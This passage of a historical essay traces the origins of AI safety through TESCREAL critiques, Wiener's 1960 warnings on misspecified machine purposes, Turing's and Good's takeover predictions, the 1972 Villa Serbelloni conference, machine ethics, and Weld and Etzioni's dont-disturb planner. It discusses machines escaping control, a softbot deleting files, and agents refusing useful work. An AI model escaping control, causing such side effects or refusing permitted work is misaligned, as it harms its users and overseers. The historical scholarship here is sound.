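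By the same reasoning, part of Gebru and Torres's argument doesn't depend on their history of eugenics. They claim that nobody can properly test a system without a defined purpose. This is a claim about engineering, and if it is true, it applies to any general-purpose chatbot, whether or not its builders know of the Extropians. A reader who rejects the history should still take the claim seriously.

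A claim's origins matter more when people accept it on trust. Someone who can't assess the arguments may be impressed that many researchers agree about the danger. If most of those researchers came from the same few forums and institutes, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The same is true of agreement among insider histories that draw on one circle of people.

A concept's origins also matter when its definition includes a value judgement. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A reader has to decide what that potential is. For a transhumanist it includes superintelligent machines and the settlement of space, so a future in which people live contentedly on Earth for a million years without either could count as an existential catastrophe. Most people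 would not call it one. Later researchers clearly kept something from transhumanism in the concept of existential risk, which is one of the field's basic concepts.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan replies to Gebru and Torres that a person can accept the argument that AI is dangerous without being a transhumanist. Someone who thinks a superintelligence might kill everyone now alive has a good reason to worry, whatever they think about colonizing space.

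### Disagreements inside the bundle

Brennan also asks whether the TESCREAL label is informative, since the people it covers disagree with each other. They disagree sharply about AI. Globaia lists Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI and set out to create "transhuman AGI", next to Yudkowsky's institute, which since 2023 has called for an international halt. The label also covers Sam Altman, whose company is trying to build AGI. If the same ideology is used to explain why some people want to build AGI and why others want to stop them, it doesn't explain much about either position.

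A defender of the label could answer that rivals often share assumptions. Goertzel and Yudkowsky both believe that superintelligence is possible and would decide humanity's future, while many people outside these circles believe neither. This reply is fair, but it supports only the smaller claim that the label may explain why these people argue about superintelligence at all, not which side they take.

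In *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, the political theorist Apolline Taillandier (2021) examines mainly American writings from the 1960s onward on three technological projects: freezing the dead, nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence. She finds three distinct ideas of the posthuman future, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. All three seem to predict a cosmic fulfilment of human destiny, but she describes them as having distinct "liberal" conceptions of historical agency, meaning who or what makes history happen.

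The Extropians trusted in spontaneous order, the idea that free individuals and markets would steer the future better than any government. Yudkowsky came to think that a small group had to get superintelligence right on the first attempt. Someone who holds his view has something close to a duty to found a safety institute, which an Extropian would have little reason to do. Histories that treat transhumanism as a single outlook leave out this change, which happened among people who all still wanted a posthuman future.

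### Safety as a strategy

In *Effective Altruism*, a working paper from the University of Antwerp, Gleiberman (2023) explains the change by calling effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". She treats safety as the language that helped it gain acceptance.

In her account, the Extropians had become an embarrassment by the late 1990s. Their libertarian politics and unlimited optimism put off the academics and officials whom other transhumanists wanted to reach. Bostrom, James Hughes, the philosopher David Pearce and others set up more respectable organisations, and transhumanists began to present their aims as humanitarian.

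Some transhumanists emphasised the lives that technology would save. In 2002 the Singularity Institute told donors that it knew of no more effective way to do good with a given amount of money. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for a cure for ageing, argued in 2006 that his cause would save more lives than any other, since over 100,000 people a day die of causes that almost never kill the young. Appeals like these still sounded like techno-optimism. Others emphasised catastrophe, and Gleiberman thinks this worked better, because people who warn about a technology are hard to accuse of overselling it. She calls the technique inoculation, in which an advocate admits some of a project's flaws early to protect the rest. The warnings also make the technology seem imminent and unavoidable.

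Her main evidence for a deliberate strategy is a 2002 essay in which Hughes urged transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make the new technologies safe, effective and fairly distributed. He said openly that this would help them win public support. The essay shows that at least one prominent transhumanist recommended talking about safety partly for political reasons.

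This falls short of showing that AI safety began as public relations. Hughes was writing about transhuman technologies in general and did not help develop the argument about AI. The order of events also poses a problem for Gleiberman's account. Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001, the year before Hughes's essay, and Gleiberman herself cites Bostrom's home page from 2001 for the belief that the singularity might end in human extinction. Yudkowsky also lost standing with other AGI researchers because he changed course in late 2002, which is not what one would expect from a campaign to gain respectability.

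Gleiberman's paper also contains the material for a simpler explanation. She discusses Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the surrounding galaxies. By his figures, settling them one second earlier would add more than 10²⁹ human lives. Although this is a strong reason to hurry, extinction would prevent all of these future lives, while a delay would prevent only a tiny fraction of them. Bostrom therefore concluded that anyone trying to maximise the number of good lives should accept delay and concentrate on reducing existential risk.

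Gleiberman calls these two aims, faster technology and fewer risks, "seemingly incongruent". They fit together well enough for someone who badly wants the posthuman future and fears losing it. Such a person would move from speed to safety without intending to mislead anyone. The premises of this reasoning may still be wrong, and many philosophers reject the idea that a person who never exists has lost anything. But it gives Bostrom a reason of his own for the change, and Gleiberman doesn't show that this reason was a pretext.

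Her claim that the early advocates of safety still wanted the technology is better supported, because they said so openly. In 2015 Bostrom said it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by it.

Gleiberman also examines funding. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. OpenAI later released ChatGPT, and other companies hurried to build larger models. Her smaller example is Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher who received safety funding through his posts at OpenAI and a Berkeley centre, and who also co-founded Covariant, a company whose robots replace warehouse workers. The grants and the company are on record, but they are better evidence of consequences than of intentions.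 Gleiberman allows that the funders may have accelerated harm "inadvertently".

Her thesis bears on whether the history is cumulative because she claims even more continuity than the insiders do. She writes that the justification changed but the core agenda "remains strikingly the same" from the Extropians to today's longtermists. She compares lists of goals, including space colonies, superintelligence, enhancement, digital minds and prediction markets, and they do overlap. Her claim fits Bostrom rather well, but it fits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute less well, since the institute now advocates stopping what it was founded to build. Gleiberman wrote in April 2023 that the predominant view among effective altruists was that halts and bans were wrong-headed, though she noted that the movement contained other views.

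### How newcomers join

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how the field reproduces itself, whereas Gebru, Torres and Gleiberman mostly write about founders. Its approach doesn't require a theory about anyone's secret motives. It calls AI safety an "epistemic community", a group with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. According to the paper, people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AGI began to form such a community in the early 2000s, and their overlapping circles eventually merged.

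They study four places where this happens:

- online community-building, through web forums and career advice
- forecasting of how AI will develop
- research papers on AI safety
- prize competitions

They argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science undergraduate who worries about the ethics of the technology. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and decides that reducing AI risk is the best use of a career. The student later builds language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Each step is reasonable, but the student has learned from one set of people what the problem is, which evidence counts and whom to trust.

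Money sped this up. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began funding the community on a large scale through his FTX Future Fund, which closed when his exchange went bankrupt later that year. Ahmed told Hendrix that the fund paid for some computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and that the professors treated the money like any other grant. She has also met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who told her they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community.

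These observations weaken any attempt to infer a researcher's beliefs from the field's origins. The professors came for research time, others for the company, and the imaginary student because she or he was worried about ethics. None of them had to want a posthuman future. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott found similar variety when they compared effective altruists' work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. They describe "various and contested ambitions", whereas Ahmed and her co-authors see one coherent community.

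The two findings are compatible if people can share methods and institutions but have different goals. This would also explain how a field could drift from its founders' aims without anyone announcing it, since newcomers could use the vocabulary and forums they inherited for their own purposes.

The field's opponents are not the only ones who observe that it is closed off. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's problems by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

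The critics are somewhat insular too. The articles by Gebru and Torres and by Ahmed and her co-authors appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday*. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had collected papers about power in AI that were having trouble finding a publisher, and that the contributors then reviewed each other's work. Earlier reviewers had often complained that the papers were too negative about a community or generalised too much about people. The editors took this as pressure not to criticise computer science. They may have been right, but Brennan makes a similar complaint about generalising, and reviewers who already share a project's outlook are less likely to notice that fault.

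### From stories about the future to policy

The critics' practical worry is that governments have limited attention. Metcalf said in the same conversation that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and he asked how many other views this crowds out. Gleiberman uses an idea from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann to describe how this might happen. A writer starts with an "if", a scenario that nobody can rule out, and moves to a "then", the preparations it would call for. Once officials are discussing those preparations, the scenario begins to seem likely, and existing problems get lower priority.

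Her example is Bostrom's 2003 statement that there was no warrant for dismissing the possibility of machines with greater-than-human intelligence within fifty years. He was only asking people to take the possibility seriously, and it seemed more far-fetched then than it does now. Nordmann's warning is still useful because it applies to any scenario that enters policy before anyone has asked how likely it is. But officials can't use it to decide which scenarios to ignore, and have to look at the evidence for each one instead.

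A critic can make the policy argument without any of this history. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take both long-term and present risks seriously. They object that debates framed around superintelligence and AGI rest on weak analysis and so undermine effective governance. If they are right, the field's priorities need to change even if its founders had good motives.

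Starting with transhumanism also leaves out older versions of the fear. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* borrows Ahmed and her co-authors' description of the field's culture, but it traces the idea that machines might come to dominate people to a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. The Extropians opened their mailing list three decades later, so the fear can't have started with them.

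## The account that begins with cybernetics and early computing

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked on a new anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War. From this work, he and several colleagues developed the science of feedback, which he named cybernetics. Soon after the war, as Bynum recounts in *Norbert Wiener’s Vision*, he began to write and lecture about how cybernetics would affect society. The case for starting the history of AI safety here is that between 1951 and 1960 Turing, Good and Wiener stated in plain English most of the worries that the internet communities took up forty years later.

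### Wiener's article of 1960

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, adapted for the journal *Science* from a lecture the previous December, Wiener (1960) argues that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, which makes them both effective and dangerous. He is responding to the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change its course. He grants that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but this may take them longer than the machine needs to finish its task. By then criticism is useless, just as working brakes don't help a driver who reacts too slowly to avoid a wall.

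His main example comes from games. A player can consider every possibility in tic-tac-toe, but checkers and chess have too many, so a program has to estimate. The simplest kind of program scores each possible move by adding up features such as pieces gained and mobility, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest score. Its opponents find it rigid. A learning machine also uses features chosen by the programmer, but from time to time it stops, goes through the record of earlier games and resets the weights to those that best fit the games it won.

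Wiener reports that after ten to twenty hours of play, checkers programs of this kind beat the people who programmed them. He concludes that they escape their makers' "completely effective control". He also acknowledges that they were clumsy in the endgame, because they used the same strategy throughout, and were only fair amateurs at chess.

Checkers has simple rules for winning, and winning is all anyone wants from the program. Wiener next imagines a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to train on war games, and somebody would have to write the rules for victory. If those rules differ from what the country wants, a problem researchers today would call a misspecified objective, the machine may win on points and sacrifice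 everything else, including the nation's survival.

Wiener finds the same pattern in stories about magic, which takes wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw" by W. W. Jacobs, a man wishes for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener's industrial version is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

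The owner could presumably have stopped the factory at any time, but he lacked information. Wiener compares his situation to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient cannot stand up because no signals come back about where the limbs are. Similarly, someone in charge of a very fast machine may have a working off switch but not know until too late that they should use it.

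Later formal work on switching machines off is mostly about whether the machine would allow it. Wiener comes close to that question only when he discusses slavery. Slave owners wanted slaves who were subservient but intelligent enough to be useful, and he thinks complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. He supposes that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters.

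This argument leads to the warning that people now quote. Some machines act too fast and irrevocably for people to interfere effectively once they have started. Before using one, Wiener writes, we should check that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", rather than a "colorful imitation" of it.

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, almost certainly wrote the checkers program, and he answered Wiener in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel* quotes him as writing that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer specified. Samuel thought that anyone who denied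 this must either believe in magic or consider human will an illusion.

Arthur Samuel's reply is a good answer to the fear that machines will rebel, and Wiener had invited it by mentioning slaves and Samuel Butler's prophecy that machines would come to dominate people. It is much weaker against the rest of Wiener's article, because the factory and the war machine do exactly what their programmers told them. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" even leave room for the danger Wiener describes, since an instruction that sounded harmless can lead to a harmful step when a machine follows its rules correctly.

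Wiener and Samuel disagreed more seriously about understanding. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in *Fortune*, sets out Samuel's view at length. Samuel said his program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, by doing in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. Wiener had said much the same about machines that outdo people without being more intelligent. This worried Wiener, because nobody can check years of analysis before the next move, but Samuel found it reassuring. Samuel also thought that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine will have, so people would necessarily stay on top.

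Samuel allowed one apparent exception, which was that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. Researchers had already built devices, such as the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, whose connections grew stronger after successful responses. But Samuel thought making a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

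Burck also reports that others estimated the parts alone would cost more than a quintillion dollars, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. They seem to have assumed that each of the brain's ten billion cells connects to every other. With the average of 100 connections per cell that Burck gives, the parts would cost about $10.5 billion.

Today's most capable systems are neural networks that learn most of their behaviour from data. They are closer to Samuel's exception than to the hand-written programs he had in mind, although they are not copies of the brain. Their developers also built them without first understanding intelligence at the level he thought necessary, so Wiener has the stronger argument on this point.

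Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In drafts of a comment on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. This was a fair summary of experience up to 1981, since computers had done a great deal of good and no machine had run out of control in the way Wiener imagined.

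Samuel preferred Wiener's earlier paper, which attributed the danger to "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not to any independent will in the machine. He believed Wiener had later abandoned this view, but a factory that ruins its owner by following his instructions is an example of the danger the earlier paper described.

### Turing and Good

Turing made a blunter prediction nine years before Wiener's article. He gave his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)* on The '51 Society, a BBC radio programme from Manchester. He thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control.

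Turing was also interested in how machines might learn, and described one whose character tends to become fixed when it receives a "pleasure" signal and to break up again when it receives "pain". But his prediction that machines would end up in charge rests only on their thinking much better than people. The danger Wiener described requires only a fast machine and a badly chosen purpose, so it could arise long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

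I. J. Good had worked with Turing on German codes during the war. In 1959, the year of Wiener's lecture, he wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. In his view, whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem. He added that "the important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings." Good thus connected rapid self-improvement with a machine's goals more than forty years before Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, though he did not say how to give a machine such an aim.

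Good's 1965 paper contains the better-known version of the argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person in all intellectual activities, and called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Safety was a small part of the paper. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, notes that Good mentioned the possibility that humanity would become redundant, but was mainly interested in theories that might help build the machine.

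In 1982, twelve years after his call for an association to discuss safeguards, Good proposed a design for an ethical machine. People would give it many examples of behaviour that others had called ethical, along with discussions of ethics. The machine would use these to form one or more consistent general theories, detailed enough for it to work out what to do in most realistic situations.

The plan looks modern because developers now train models on human writing and human judgements. This similarity does not show that any of them learned the method from Good. His machine was also supposed to arrive at explicit theories, which nobody can simply read out of a present-day neural network. Over 23 years, Good suggested a goal, a condition on the machine's character, a public association and a training method. All four are recognisable as AI safety, but none grew into a research programme at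 the time.

### The conference at Villa Serbelloni

In June 1972, a group of researchers met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in Italy to discuss the dangers. Donald Michie organised the conference, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid for it. Michie had broken codes at Bletchley Park, where he and Good were close friends, and by then he directed a department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh.

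Powell names ten participants, all men. Nine were machine intelligence researchers from universities or companies such as IBM, Xerox and Mitsubishi. McCarthy and Michie were the best known. The tenth, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, was a director of the Bank of Scotland and attended as a layman. Michie's wife Jean Hayes Michie, a psychologist, also attended, but the organisers counted her among the participants' wives, and the written outline of the conference omits her. The villa's director, William Olson, wrote afterwards that the group had badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers".

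Cordell Green of Stanford wrote up the risks they discussed:

- people losing their freedom as they hand decisions over to machines
- people losing control because they cannot understand complex systems
- autonomous networks that run cities and disregard human values
- help for "political megalomaniacs"
- "democratic tyranny" through better means of detection, persuasion and coercion
- "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence"

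Michie also handed out a questionnaire on the first and last days. He asked when machines would have roughly the intelligence of an adult human, on a scale from five to fifty years, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". He later published the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists to the same survey.

Much of this is close to present-day AI safety. Powell compares Michie's questionnaire with the expert surveys that people now use to justify attention to advanced AI. The group proposed research on programs that understand other programs to deal with the loss of control, an idea that could appear in a research agenda today. But most of the dangers on Green's list come from what governments, companies and ambitious people might do with the machines. The list does not include human extinction, and the participants could not agree whether people merging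 with computers into "mixed societies" would be good or bad.

They were also far less willing to act. McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate" and expected AI itself to help people foresee the consequences of their policies. In a signed conclusion, the group acknowledged important social consequences but said machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

Powell considers the claim that it was too early disingenuous. She argues that the participants were speculating freely and that postponement suited people whose funding was in danger. The mathematician James Lighthill had just submitted a report to the British government that criticised Michie's work in particular. In April 1971 Michie had planned a conference about threats, with "social responsibility" in its title. By the time it took place, the title had "social implications" instead, and Green's outline contained roughly as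 many benefits as risks.

The timing is suggestive, but Powell writes only that Lighthill's report "might have influenced" Michie's priorities. The participants may also have believed what they said, since AI could do very little in 1972. The charge of bad faith fits Michie least well. After the conference he asked for £4,000 to continue the work for two years and tried to arrange further meetings in Greece for 1974, 1975 and 1976. He raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977 and proposed an undergraduate course. His colleagues showed so little interest that he turned to a historian and to Labour politicians instead.

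The later literature rarely mentions the conference. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden mentioned it in a 2016 book on AI and wrote that McCarthy had refused to go, but the Rockefeller Foundation's records list him as an expert speaker.

### Who had read whom

Good's intelligence explosion, one of the central arguments of early computing, demonstrably passed from one group to the next. Michie gave Good's 1965 paper to the people at Villa Serbelloni, and Vinge brought the argument to the Extropians in the 1990s. Good had worked with Turing, but that does not prove he took his worry from him. Good's other three texts did not spread as well.

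The available evidence suggests that Wiener's article had much less influence. Powell lists it among the works that Michie left out of his selected reading for the conference, only twelve years after it appeared in *Science*. Muehlhauser's 2012 chronicle quotes Butler, Turing and Good but never names Wiener. Muehlhauser's list of 34 works that he thought Yudkowsky should have cited also omits Wiener, although it includes Warren McCulloch, another early cyberneticist.

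The chronicle does contain one possible trace of Wiener. It quotes Minsky's 1984 warning that our servants may misinterpret our goals, in which Minsky refers to the Sorcerer's Apprentice and to "The Monkey's Paw" by W. W. Jacobs. Wiener had used both stories in 1960 to make almost the same point, and both men worked at MIT, so Minsky may well have got them from him. But the stories are popular, and Burck opened his 1964 article with the Sorcerer's Apprentice without crediting Wiener.

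Better evidence comes from the LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, which must date from 2009 or later because the site did not exist before then. Its author is "struck by the strong overlap" between Wiener's article and themes that members had been discussing. The post compares passages with *Creating Friendly AI*, one of Yudkowsky's essays about wishes, and a debate over whether people will build AI as a tool or as an agent. Someone who had learned these ideas from Wiener would probably not have been struck by the overlap. This is only one reader's reaction, but it suggests that the forum had developed its arguments without him.

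Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has since made Wiener's sentence familiar. He quoted it in a 2017 TED talk and in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), next to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. In the talk he quoted only the words about the purpose put into the machine and left out the condition that nobody can efficiently interfere with it. The shortened sentence is a neat definition of the alignment problem. Russell did pass Wiener's idea on to the researchers who learned it from him, but they were already working on the problem by then and came to see Wiener as a forerunner only afterwards.

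Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* goes further and says that Wiener's concerns have "no doubt influenced" the people who voice such concerns now, but it gives no evidence. It also treats cybernetics as his name for AI, which makes the connection between his concerns and current ones look more direct than it was. It mainly argues, sceptically, that the debate has stayed the same for three quarters of a century and that Wiener's prophecies have not come true. A comment under the essay draws the opposite conclusion, that a worry people have had for so long is probably well founded. Neither conclusion follows, because the age of a warning is little evidence of whether it is correct. Wiener also gave no date for his predictions, and was mostly describing what would happen if people used certain machines carelessly.

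### What later readers left out

Wiener would probably have accepted the alignment problem as his own. In 1949 he wrote an essay for the *New York Times*, which never printed it. In a draft quoted by Pessimists Archive, he warned that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask". But the essay was also about factories, and labour was one of his main concerns.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, published a year later, Wiener expected the demand for purely repetitive factory work to end abruptly. He thought farm workers had some protection because they had to cover so much ground, tend different crops and cope with the weather. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints a passage in which Wiener describes union officials as experts in wages and working conditions who were quite unprepared for questions about "the very existence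 of labor". He thought this put the founders of cybernetics in an uncomfortable moral position.

The journalist John Markoff, who wrote about the unpublished essay for the *New York Times*, quotes its best-known phrase, "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". Wiener expected this revolution if people adopted automatic factories but continued to value human beings as the existing factory system did. The machines may work as intended. The harm comes from their owners' purposes, which a better-aligned machine would only carry out more efficiently.

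The military was just as important to Wiener. In his autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he recalls deciding that he had to turn from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" and warn everyone about the dangers of the new developments. Quoting only his sentence about the machine's purpose leaves out the preceding example of the war machine and the question of whether anyone should build one.

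Other writers of the time shared his concern with human responsibility. Burck summarises a *Science* article in which David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur Kobler warned that computers give neat, decisive answers that tempt people to skip value judgements. For example, a program might choose a new highway's route from physical factors alone, without accounting for how ugly the road will be. They also feared that military systems would react so fast that the people nominally in charge would have no time to judge. Burck found their case one-sided and argued that any company that let a machine do its thinking would soon lose out to competitors. That may be true of companies, but the military might discover such a mistake only in a war.

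In *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener treats judging human purposes as a matter of ethics and of "the whole normative side of religion". He was asking what people ought to want from machines as well as how to make machines do it. Wiener ends the 1960 article by saying that scientists can see only a small part of a process that takes generations. Even those who believe science serves human ends have to keep checking that belief, he writes, and they cannot assume that the faster they put new powers to use, the better.

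## The account that begins with machine ethics

Machine ethics is academic work on building moral constraints or moral reasoning into machines. The science writer M. Mitchell Waldrop coined the name in *A Question of Responsibility* (1987), thirteen years before Yudkowsky and his co-founders set up the Singularity Institute. A history that starts here gives AI safety older and more academic origins than one that starts with the mailing lists.

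Waldrop opened with Isaac Asimov, who in 1940 had grown tired of stories in which robots destroy their creators. Asimov began writing about robots as engineered products with built-in safeguards. The First of his three Laws of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two. Waldrop argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it, so people should choose those values deliberately. He called for "a theory and practice of machine ethics" in the spirit of Asimov's laws.

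### Rules, learning or both

In 2000 the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" in an AI journal. In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* (Allen, 2010), Allen recalls that he found the question on a leading AI researcher's list of topics where philosophers could help. He worked on animal minds rather than ethics, so he brought in Varner, an ethicist. They started by asking whether a computer could compute what the theories of Immanuel Kant or Jeremy Bentham require.

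Ethical theories are hard to program into machines. Bentham's utilitarianism ranks actions by their consequences for everyone's well-being, but those consequences continue without limit, so a program that tried to add them all up would never finish. Philosophers' principles also often recommend incompatible actions or none at all, as Allen, Wallach and Smit point out in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006).

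Allen later called this approach "top-down", because the programmer starts from an ethical theory and turns it into software. In a "bottom-up" approach, the machine acquires acceptable behaviour through a process modelled on evolution, a child's development or trial and error, among other models (Wallach 2007). Top-down rules are explicit, so they can also be used to explain a decision. With learning, the programmer does not have to state the rules, but Allen and colleagues warn that learning is unreliable even for producing moral human beings.

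Allen thought that moral agents need both dispositions and principles. Nobody has time to calculate every consequence before acting, so an agent needs dispositions to react acceptably. Afterwards it can judge its actions against its principles and adjust its dispositions.

The 2000 paper also proposed a Moral Turing Test. An interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a person and one by a machine, with nothing to indicate which is which. The machine fails if the interrogator identifies it more often than chance, so a machine that behaved noticeably better than people would also fail. Allen and colleagues note that matching people may be too low a standard.

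By 2005 there was enough work for a symposium on machine ethics, held by the main American AI association, the AAAI. Allen and colleagues mention four contributions:

- a program that learned to apply the rules of informed consent by weighing duties that can give way to stronger ones
- an attempt to automate deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission
- an artificial neural network that evaluated ethical decisions
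- a tool for analysing rules through cases

Two of the symposium's editors, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, became leading figures in the field. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) warned AI researchers that making ethical decisions every day doesn't make anyone an expert in ethics.

Wendell Wallach and Allen brought work on the subject together in their book *Moral Machines* (2009). They asked how to improve the machines that people were already building, many of which could cause harm but had no way to take it into account. Allen explains that they distinguished two levels of machine morality. A machine has operational morality when its designers can foresee the situations it will meet and specify the right response to each. In more open settings, it needs functional morality, which is some built-in ability to notice what is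 ethically relevant and choose accordingly.

### Programming the First Law

Two computer scientists at the University of Washington, Weld and Etzioni (1994), did the most precise early work, though they did not call it machine ethics. In *The First Law of Robotics*, they asked how to program Asimov's First Law and began with two examples of failure. A construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A "softbot", or software robot, ordered to bring disk use below 90 per cent, deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up to tape.

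Their agent uses a planner, a program that takes a description of the world, a goal and a set of actions with known effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. If the goal is to free disk space, an ordinary planner treats deleting the file paper.tex as equivalent to any other way of freeing the same amount.

Weld and Etzioni added an instruction called dont-disturb, which names a condition that the agent must not make false. For the disk cleaner, the condition could be that every item is either on tape or still a file on the disk. Let C be the condition, W₀ the description of the world at the start and Wⱼ the description after the plan's j-th action. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j and every choice θ of particular objects,

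if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

The sign ⊨ means "implies", and Cθ is the condition applied to particular objects, such as paper.tex. Whatever met the condition at the start must still meet it after every step. The agent doesn't have to repair existing violations. If it must keep a user's files private and one of them is already public, it can leave that file alone, but it must not expose any others. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb instruction, so these instructions can't contradict each other.

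Before the planner adds an action, it checks the action's effects against each constraint. If an effect could break one, the planner has four options:

- Disavow: the effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new damage and can go into the plan.
- Confront: the effect happens only in certain circumstances, and the planner makes sure they don't obtain.
- Evade: the planner arranges matters so that the effect no longer breaks the constraint.
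- Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another way.

In the example, paper.tex is not on tape, so deleting it would break the constraint. The planner can't disavow the deletion, because the file exists at the start, and can't confront it, because the command always deletes the file. It can evade the problem by copying the file to tape first, or refuse and look for something else to delete. If there is no safe plan, the agent should turn the user down, because dont-disturb takes priority over orders.

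A second instruction, restore, is weaker. The condition has to hold again only at the end of the plan, and a direct order overrides the instruction. For example, the agent may uncompress a mail file to search for an old message, then compress the file again. The planner first finds a safe plan for the user's goal, then adds cleanup goals and abandons any it can't achieve.

This method can leave a mess unnecessarily. If two actions would achieve the goal and the planner chooses the one with permanent effects, it doesn't go back to try the other. Weld and Etzioni had not encountered this problem in the cases they investigated. They thought this was partly because most actions on computers and in kitchens are reversible.

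They had considered giving the agent a complete ranking of states of the world instead. The agent would then have to search for the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every possible plan. Their constraints are less expressive, but checking them takes little computation. The time to check an action grows with the number of its effects multiplied by the length of the constraint, although finding a plan that passes can still take very long.

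### From files to side effects

The deleted files are what *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls a negative side effect, but Weld and Etzioni solved an easier version of the problem. Somebody has to write down every condition their system should protect. An agent with a rule about files could still free disk space in another harmful way that nobody had thought to forbid. Later researchers wanted agents to avoid damage that nobody had listed, even when the agents learn from experience and have no reliable description of what their actions do.

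Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that its actions always have the predicted effects, and that nothing else changes the world. Under the last assumption, the starting state is the same as the state the world would be in if the agent did nothing. Once other people are active, these two states differ, and an agent that restores the starting state may undo their work.

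Weld and Etzioni noticed a version of this when they discussed an agent that cleans up after everyone, which might start tidying while a person was still using things. They also had trouble extending their method to the second half of the First Law, which covers harm through inaction. An agent with a duty to prevent all harm might spend all its time looking for danger and refuse useful work. Their closing questions include how to relax their assumptions and how to handle trade-offs. They wrote, "To make an omelet, you have to break some eggs," but did not know how to tell an agent how much harm to accept.

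### AI safety before the name

This work clearly counts as AI safety under a broad definition. Weld and Etzioni wanted to stop machines from "causing us harm in the process of obeying our orders", which is close to Wiener's worry about machines that grant wishes literally. They wrote definitions that other researchers could test, gave a procedure for applying them, and listed its weaknesses. They presented this at a major AI conference seven years before *Creating Friendly AI*, whose two main design proposals were much further from working code.

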